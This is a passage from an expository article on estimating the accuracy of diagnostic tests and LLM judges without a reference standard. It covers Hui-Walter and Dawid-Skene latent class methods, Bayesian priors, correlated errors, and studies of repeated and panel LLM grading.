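If the reference were perfect, the index test's sensitivity would be 80.0% in the first population and 93.0% in the second. If the index test were perfect, the reference's sensitivity would be 61.7% in the first and 85.6% in the second. Hui and Walter assume that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, so neither test can be perfect. Apart from the solution with swapped labels, only the true error rates fit both tables. The change in apparent accuracy with prevalence, which is misleading in a single study, is used here to estimate the reference's errors.

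*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions:

- prevalence differs between the populations,
- each test has the same error rates in both,
- the tests' errors are conditionally independent.

The first assumption matters because having as many data points as unknowns isn't sufficient. If both populations had a prevalence of 10%, there would still nominally be six data points for six unknowns, but the second table would repeat the first. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

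The second assumption can fail because of the spectrum effect described earlier. An evaluator could use the same design with two LLM judges and two models of different accuracy, but would have to assume that each judge has the same error rates on both models.

Hui and Walter also gave a general rule for the number of populations needed. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* states it as at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations for R tests. Two tests therefore need at least two populations, and three tests need at least one. No number of populations is enough for a single test, where the formula divides by zero.

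Even when all the assumptions hold, the method can require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper about a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, simulated studies in two populations of equal size but different prevalence. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points took 50,000 samples. If researchers knew which animals were infected, they could reach that precision with about 320 infected animals.

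### Dawid and Skene's method

In medicine, the "tests" are often people, who often choose between more than two grades. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) extended the approach to such cases. In its data, five anaesthetists, working from a standard form, rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times.

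Each anaesthetist has a separate table of error rates, which gives their chance of awarding each grade to patients who truly belong in each category. The table can represent an anaesthetist who confuses grades 2 and 3 but always recognises grade 4.

If we knew the patients' true grades, we could estimate the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could use Bayes' rule to estimate the true grades. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two:

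1. Guess each patient's true grade, for instance from the share of raters who chose each grade.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and calculate each rater's error rates and the share of patients in each category. A patient with a 70% chance of being a 2 counts as 0.7 of a patient in that category.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate every patient's chances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

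This is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" method. Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the model as they were before.

The three graders from the earlier example illustrate both qualities. Starting with the majority vote as the first guess, the estimates of their accuracy develop like this:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
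|---|---|---|---|
| Using the majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one more round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three more rounds | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| True values | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Scoring against the majority vote overestimates the accuracy of B and C, because their own votes help decide what counts as correct. One round removes about half of that error, but A's estimated accuracy has barely begun to rise after three rounds.

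The algorithm can't make up for a shortage of data. With a four-point scale, each rater has 12 independent error rates, so the anaesthetists' model has 60, plus three for the shares of patients in each category. Dawid and Skene had only 315 ratings from which to estimate these 63 unknowns. According to Walter and Irwig, such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples. Dawid and Skene tested the stability of their estimates by leaving out some of the raters or patients.

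When data are sparse, the algorithm can estimate an error rate of exactly zero. This happens if a category contains only a few patients and a rater happens to grade them all correctly. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, find such estimates in the original paper and consider them implausible. Their software, rater, uses a Bayesian version of the model. Its default setting has roughly the same effect as adding eight earlier ratings by each rater in each category, 60% of them correct. This keeps the estimates away from 0% and 100%. It also makes swapped labels less likely, because it builds in the assumption that raters are usually right.

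With only two categories, Dawid and Skene's model is the standard latent class model for diagnostic tests. Researchers in language processing also use it to combine labels from many crowd workers.

### Prior knowledge in place of more data

Bayesian methods can also produce estimates when there are too few data points. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) applied them to two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Examining stool samples under a microscope found the worm in 24.7% of the refugees, while an antibody test was positive for 77.2%.

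Using two tests in one population gives only three data points for five unknowns, so earlier researchers treated some of the unknowns as exactly known. Joseph and colleagues argue that nobody has exact values and that the choice of which unknowns to fix is often arbitrary, so they gave every unknown a prior distribution. A panel of experts on tropical diseases supplied 95% ranges for the error rates, based on published research and clinical opinion. The prior for prevalence treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

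They combined the priors with the data using the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the error rates, much as the EM algorithm does. Given a prevalence and error rates, it randomly draws how many people in each cell of the two-by-two table are infected. It then uses those numbers to draw a new prevalence and new error rates, and repeats. EM gives a single best value for each unknown, while the Gibbs sampler's many draws show the range of plausible values.

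| | Expert range | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | none | 76% | 52–91% |
| Stool test: sensitivity | 5–45% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Stool test: specificity | 90–100% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Antibody test: sensitivity | 65–95% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Antibody test: specificity | 35–100% | 67% | 36–95% |

The estimated prevalence is three times the rate the stool test found. The data narrowed the range for both sensitivities, but the final interval for the antibody test's specificity is nearly the same as the experts' range. By this estimate, only about 39 of the refugees were uninfected, so few people could have had a false positive.

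The interval for prevalence is wide, but narrower than the interval from either test alone (41–98% for the stool test and 23–99% for the antibody test). It still depends on the experts being right. Testing more refugees would not remove that dependence, because with two tests and one population, different combinations of prevalence and test accuracy would still fit the data equally well, and only the priors could favour one over another. Lewis and Torgerson therefore insist that researchers justify any informative prior rather than guess.

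### Ranking models from LLM judges' grades

AI evaluators often want to know only which of several models is best. This is easier to determine than every model's accuracy, and Vossler and colleagues worked out when LLM judges can identify the best model without any trusted labels.

For right-or-wrong grading, a single judge is enough to rank models if it beats chance and its error rates are the same for every model. The share of answers it marks correct then rises linearly with a model's true accuracy, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the error rates. A poor judge requires more questions. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity would mark correct 57% of the answers from a model that is right 70% of the time and 58% from one that is right 80% of the time. About 19,000 questions would be needed for that one-point gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

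The result also holds if judges favour their own answers, provided there are at least two judges and four models, because the evaluator can leave out each judge's verdicts on itself. Suppose models X and Y judge each other and also models C and D, which don't judge anyone. Y accepts 50% of C's answers, 60% of D's and 58% of X's, so X's accuracy must lie 80% of the way from C's to D's. X accepts 40% of C's answers, 64% of D's and 52% of Y's, which puts Y halfway between C and D. From most to least accurate, the models are therefore D, X, Y and C.

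With three or more grades, this reasoning breaks down. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models as wrong (0 points), partly right (1 point) or right (2 points):

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's grades | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Model B, judge's grades | 40 | 16 | 44 | 1.04 |
| Model A, true grades if the judge is harsh | 5 | 75 | 20 | 1.15 |
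| Model B, true grades if the judge is harsh | 36 | 20 | 44 | 1.08 |

If the judge is perfect, model B is better. But if the judge marks a fifth of both models' partly right answers as wrong, model A is better, because it gave many more partly right answers. Both explanations produce exactly the same grades, so grading more questions can't show which is correct. Vossler and colleagues prove that on any scale with more than two grades, some pairs of models have this problem.

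Their proof uses only the overall distribution of grades that each judge gives each model, and adding judges doesn't help when that is the only information used. Dawid and Skene also used information about which judges agreed on which answers. By Walter and Irwig's count, three raters using a three-grade scale provide 26 data points for 20 unknowns. Patterns of agreement could therefore resolve some of these cases, but only if the judges' errors were independent, and language models' errors often overlap.

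Despite the theorem, some rankings on a longer scale are not in doubt. If a judge gives one model mostly the lowest grade and another mostly the highest, almost any plausible set of error rates will put the two models in the same order. Vossler and colleagues therefore propose checking each dataset separately. They fit a Bayesian model with one prior for how well the judges distinguish the grades and another for how much the judges' behaviour varies between models, then vary the priors to see whether the ranking changes.

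They tried this on five benchmarks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro have multiple-choice questions, and the judges marked the answers right or wrong. Omni-MATH has competition mathematics problems, with answers given one of three grades. MTBench has conversations and SummEval has summaries of news articles, which were graded on a five-point scale. For the first three benchmarks, the judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, chosen because they were imperfect.

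Changing the prior for the judges' quality hardly affected the rankings. Letting the judges' behaviour vary greatly between models also made little difference on GPQA, MTBench and SummEval, where the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The number of grades didn't determine which rankings were stable. MMLU-Pro has only two, but the theorem for two grades doesn't apply once a judge's error rates differ between models. The models on MTBench were far enough apart to keep their order, while those on Omni-MATH were close together.

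Vossler and colleagues then compared their rankings with the true ones. The alternative in this table, the bootstrap, averages the judges' grades and calculates intervals by resampling the questions, as if the judges were always right. Coverage is the share of models whose true rank fell inside its 95% interval:

| Benchmark | Correlation, Bayesian | Correlation, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap |
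|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.94 | 0.88 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.79 | 0.77 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92% | 73% |
| MTBench | 1.00 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

The Bayesian rankings are only slightly better than those from simple averages. The larger gain is in the intervals, which are wider because they include uncertainty about the judges. Even so, the intervals on Omni-MATH missed the true rank of about a quarter of the models. The "true" ranks on that benchmark are less certain, since the same LLM judges produced them after seeing a reference solution.

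These results depend on the main model's prior, which rules out swapped labels by assuming that a judge's grades shift upwards as the true grade rises. When Vossler and colleagues used a prior without this restriction, the estimated ranking of models on MMLU-Pro was nearly the reverse of the true one (correlation −0.89), because the statistical model estimated that a judge accepted 84% of wrong answers and 63% of right ones.

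Vossler and colleagues also tried prediction-powered inference with trusted labels for 5% of the questions. On Omni-MATH, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.79, the same as without labels, but coverage rose from 74% to about 90%. On GPQA, coverage stayed at 89% and the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.77, probably because so few labels gave a noisy estimate of each model's score.

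## When do latent class estimates go wrong?

If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, a latent class model that assumes independent errors counts their agreement on those mistakes as evidence of accuracy. It then overestimates the accuracy of both tests and can underestimate that of a third test whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

### Two graders who share errors

The three graders in the earlier example are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of 1,000 answers, half of them correct. If their errors are independent, graders A and B are both wrong on 2% of the answers. If they are instead both wrong on 5%, perhaps because the same confident style misleads both, the covariance of their verdicts rises from 0.12 to 0.15, even though each grader is as accurate as before. The other two covariances stay at 0.08 and 0.06.

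An evaluator who still assumes independence, with half the answers correct, gets

J_A² = (0.15 × 0.08) / (0.06 × 0.25) = 0.8

so A's estimated J is 0.89 instead of 0.8. B's is 0.67 instead of 0.6, and C's is 0.36 instead of 0.4. C looks worse because the model now thinks A is nearly always right, and C agrees with A no more often than before. In general, if shared errors multiply the covariance of two graders by k, their estimated J values grow by a factor of √k and the third grader's shrinks by the same factor.

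The damage depends on which graders share errors. Here are the accuracies that the model would estimate in three cases, although the true ones are always 90%, 80% and 70%:

| Graders with shared errors | Correlation of their errors | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| A and B | 0.25 | 94.7% | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| B and C | 0.33 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 78.3% |

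In the last row, the best grader appears no better than the worst.

The evaluator could not detect this from the data, because three graders leave no degrees of freedom for testing the model. When A and B share errors in this example, the independence model and a model with the true overlap both reproduce the count of every combination of verdicts exactly. A third model, in which shared errors add 0.05 to the covariance, also fits exactly and puts the graders' accuracies at 86.5%, 77.4% and 71.9%.

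The model is also too confident about individual answers. All three graders accept 270 of the 1,000 answers. The independence model gives each of these a 99.5% chance of being correct, which implies that one or two are wrong, but seven or eight actually are.

Even so, treating one of the graders as the answer key can be worse. With B as the key, A would score 80% and C 62%, both further from the truth than the latent class estimates. In simulations, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*) found that wrongly assuming independence causes bias and unreliable intervals, but is still much better than assuming an imperfect test is perfect.

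### Different models, equally good fit

A researcher who suspects shared errors can add them to the model, but must then decide what form they take. For example, the researcher could assume that cases range smoothly from easy to hard for all the tests, or that some cases are so clear that every test classifies them correctly.

In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that choosing the wrong form biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for studying schistosomiasis tests, reports that the two forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few medical studies could run more than ten tests on every patient.

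*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most nevertheless made the simpler assumption of independence. More than a quarter of the 64 reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

Checking a latent class model's fit gives limited protection against wrong estimates. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated studies modelled on three real ones. At sample sizes typical of diagnostic research, the standard tests of fit often missed violations of independence that were large enough to matter.

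A check for correlated errors can also flag the wrong tests. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors, and only among ill people. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence, and fitted the independence model to every dataset. They then applied a common check that compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts. It flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of datasets, and tests 3 and 4, which did not have correlated errors, in 64.9%.

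Comparing observed with predicted agreement can point to the wrong pair of tests because the model adjusts its estimates to fit the strongest agreement in the data. In one scenario, all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people because of their shared errors, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for tests 1 and 2 but only 79% for tests 3 and 4. A researcher who then added a dependence term for tests 3 and 4 would be correcting the wrong pair. The check worked as intended in a few scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but there the independence model's estimates were already close to the truth.

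The same check detected a problem with the model in 74.3% of datasets overall, and in 58.5% of those with 500 people. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by about 9 percentage points, and its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. In studies of 5,000 people, they contained it only about 5% of the time, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value.

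### Remedies and their price

Adding a dependence term for each pair of tests uses up data points quickly. Four tests leave six spare data points, but each of the six pairs may share errors among both ill and healthy people, which adds 12 unknowns. Five tests supply 31 data points for 31 unknowns. A sixth test raises the data points to 63 and the unknowns to 43, but many of the 64 combinations of results will be rare or absent in a study of ordinary size. A new test also helps less if it shares errors with the old ones.

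Researchers therefore usually add only the dependence terms they have reason to expect, for instance between two tests that both detect antibodies. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) argues that this reason must come partly from a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among ill people even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations.

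Latent class estimates can be biased even when the model includes the right dependence terms. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data modelled on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, plus a harder scenario in which four of five tests shared errors among both ill and healthy people. Models with the relevant dependence terms were generally much less biased than the independence model. But in the tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 children, even the model that had generated the data overestimated the sensitivity of culture by an average of 7 points. The bias was substantially smaller with 5,000 children.

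They also tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull small terms towards zero, so that the pairs didn't have to be chosen in advance. When only ill people had shared errors and the model allowed for dependence only among them, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. In the harder scenario, only about half of the models fitted to data from 5,000 people settled on stable estimates. The estimates from 2,000 people were still biased, but less than those that assumed independence.

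Outside knowledge of a single test can be more effective. Suppose an earlier study established that grader A is right 90% of the time, so J_A is 0.8. If only A and B share errors, the evaluator can use A's covariance with C to calculate that J_C is 0.4, then use C's covariance with B to calculate that J_B is 0.6. Both values are correct, and the evaluator can also work out that shared errors added 0.03 to the covariance of A and B. But if the earlier study had wrongly put A's accuracy at 95%, the same steps would give accuracies of 83.8% for B and 67.8% for C. These are nearly the same wrong answers as the independence model gives, and A and B would seem to share no errors.

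In practice, researchers express such knowledge as a prior. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* estimates how much a new test adds to an existing one. It uses priors for the existing test's sensitivity and specificity because the data alone can't identify the model. Its simulations show that ignoring shared errors overstates what the new test adds.

Trusted labels provide evidence about shared errors. If an expert checks 200 of the 1,000 answers at random, A and B will both have been wrong on about 10 of them, compared with about 4 if their errors were independent. This explains the finding in the NIH summary that a small share of trusted results makes the assumed form of dependence matter much less. The expert must be right, and the sample must be chosen at random or with known probabilities.

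The FDA says that researchers may be able to estimate sensitivity and specificity without a reference standard, but only in rare circumstances, and recommends that they consult one of its statisticians first. Researchers who go ahead can at least show how much their estimates depend on the model. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* does this for four algorithms that identify pneumonia from patients' records. It fits one model that assumes the algorithms' errors are independent and others that allow correlated errors between particular algorithms, such as the one that reads diagnostic codes and the one that uses radiology.

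The STARD-BLCM reporting standard extends the general checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies to Bayesian latent class models. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* used it to audit published studies, with three reviewers checking each article against it. Such a checklist makes a study's assumptions easier to see, but a fully reported model can still be wrong.

### Ten verdicts from the same model

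Evaluators often have one LLM judge grade the same answer several times and then combine the verdicts. A latent class model can treat these verdicts as separate tests only if the judge's errors on an answer are independent across attempts.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested this assumption with 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. The items were 150 responses from VerifyBench, where about half the responses were correct, and 100 from VerifyBench-Hard, where about a quarter were. Each model graded each item ten times under each of three prompts: the benchmark's own prompt, a version that also asked for a difficulty rating, and one that withheld the reference answer. The seven models, three prompts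 and two sets of items make 42 settings. Human labels, which the latent class models did not use, served as the truth.

To measure how much the repeated verdicts tell an evaluator, Zhang and Martinez used a formula from survey sampling:

effective number of ratings = number of ratings / [1 + (number of ratings − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is between two verdicts on the same item, calculated separately for correct and incorrect responses. On the balanced set it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding more ratings hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. For the least correlated judge under the benchmark's own prompt, the formula predicts that doubling the ratings to 20 would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89. The correlation had no clear relation to model size.

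The standard latent class model can give wrong estimates when a judge repeats its errors. As an extreme case, suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity grades 1,000 answers ten times each, always repeating its first verdict, and half of the answers are correct. It accepts 600 answers every time and rejects the other 400 every time. Because the model assumes that repeated verdicts on an answer are independent given whether the answer is correct, it treats their perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy. It therefore estimates that the judge makes no errors and that 60% of the answers are correct.

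The real judges were less extreme, but the result was similar. In all 42 settings, the standard model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts) excluded the value calculated from the human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points.

### A model that allows for repeated mistakes

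Zhang and Martinez's remedy is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own chance of acceptance. A judge may then accept one wrong response nearly every time and another almost never. The chances for correct responses vary around one average, and the chances for wrong responses vary around another. The model adds one unknown, the correlation between verdicts on the same item, which determines how widely the chances vary. If this correlation is zero, the model is the same as the standard one.

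Three ratings per item are enough for the standard model, but the new model generally needs five because it also estimates the correlation. With four, two very different explanations can fit the results equally well. In the paper's example, one explanation is that half of the responses are correct and the judge accepts 15% of the wrong ones. The other is that only 25% are correct and the judge accepts 38% of the wrong ones. Telling them apart takes a fifth rating. If the judge never changes its verdict, no number of ratings is enough.

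The table shows how often each model's 95% intervals contained the value from the human labels:

| Items | Model | Share of correct responses | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Standard | 62% | 0% | 24% |
| Balanced | Beta-binomial | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Hard | Standard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | Beta-binomial | 90% | 57% | 67% |

The improvement comes largely from wider intervals. On the balanced items, the average width of the interval for the false acceptance rate grew from 4 to 53 percentage points. An interval this wide correctly indicates that the ratings provide little information about the judge's accuracy, but it doesn't help much in correcting a score.

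Most of the failures on the hard items came from seven settings in which the judge had no reference answer and performed at or below chance. The latent class model assumes that a judge accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, so in these settings it swapped the correct and wrong labels. In the 35 settings where that assumption held, the intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 31 and the false rejection rate in all 35.

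How well the model can sort individual responses depends on Youden's J. Zhang and Martinez measured this as the chance that a correct response gets a higher estimated probability of being correct than a wrong one does, which is 50% for guessing:

| Judge's J | Correct response ranked higher | Average error in the share of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 48% | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 70% | 12.0 points |
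| 0.5 to 0.8 | 85% | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 96% | 2.7 points |

An evaluator without labels doesn't know the judge's J, so Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating it from a small labelled sample before trusting an unsupervised model.

Their simulations also show that the beta-binomial model helps less as repeated verdicts become more correlated. The simulations used ten ratings for each of 250 items, with the two error rates summing to 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial estimate was 1.6 points too low on average, compared with 8.7 for the standard model. With a correlation of 0.9, where ten ratings are little better than one, it was 18.7 points too low, compared with 21.7, and only 36% of its intervals contained the true value. Several of the real judges had correlations close to 0.9. The simulations calculated intervals differently from the main study, so their coverage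 figures aren't directly comparable.

Human labels fix part of the problem. In the 35 settings where J was positive, revealing the truth for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the share of correct responses from 12.2 to 2.7 points. These figures flatter the method, because the labelled items had nearly the same share of correct responses as the whole set, which an evaluator could not arrange without knowing the truth. A separate simulation labelled 50 of 500 items at random:

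| Method | Typical error, J = 0.75 | Typical error, J = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model with labels | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Labels alone | 6.8 points | 6.5 points |

A good judge's ratings add useful information to the labels. When the judge is poor, the beta-binomial model does no better than the labels alone, and plain prediction-powered inference does worse. This comparison favours the beta-binomial model because the same model generated the data. When J was positive, labels did not improve the sorting of individual responses in either the simulation or the benchmark.

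The measured correlations come from fairly small models judging 250 items from one kind of task at one sampling temperature. Zhang and Martinez do not claim that other models would give the same figures. They treated the human labels as correct, although they found some hard to decide. If a label is wrong and a judge rightly contradicts it ten times, they count ten correlated errors.

### Panels of different models

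Different models also make overlapping errors, so using a panel of models doesn't avoid the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap on four tasks, using nine judges (including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) from seven model families. Three of the tasks involved inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the truth. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

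On MNLI, the main inference task, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula that Zhang and Martinez used for repeated ratings, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

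Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the judges' verdicts. This table compares its accuracy with that of a majority vote, the best single judge and a simulated panel whose members were as accurate as the real ones but made independent errors:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
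| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid and Skene's method was hardly better than a majority vote on any task and was worse on MNLI. It gives more weight to judges who agree with the others, but when errors overlap, those may be the judges who share the most common mistakes. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel, but an evaluator needs trusted labels to identify that judge.

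Some of the overlap on the inference tasks may not be error, because many of the items are ambiguous and several models could reasonably choose an answer that most people didn't. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, they were worth 2.0.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference on MNLI, where the correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

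*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a larger benefit from mixing model families. Errors in its panel of 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, which shows that a panel's size is a poor guide to its reliability when errors are correlated. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

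These correlations are large enough to badly bias a latent class model's estimates. Suppose the errors of graders A, B and C had a pairwise correlation of 0.39, as on MNLI. The independence model would estimate their accuracies at 91.2%, 90.5% and 82.5%, when they are 90%, 80% and 70%. It would again fit the data perfectly. The weaker graders' accuracies are overestimated the most, because those graders make more errors that can coincide with another grader's.

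The models in Kohli's panel date from 2024 and 2025, and the errors of newer models may overlap more or less. An evaluator can measure this overlap on a labelled sample from their own task. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items, roughly the size of the calibration sets discussed earlier. The evaluator can also use those labels to estimate the error rates of the panel's majority verdict directly, treating it as a single judge, without assuming anything about how its members' errors are related.
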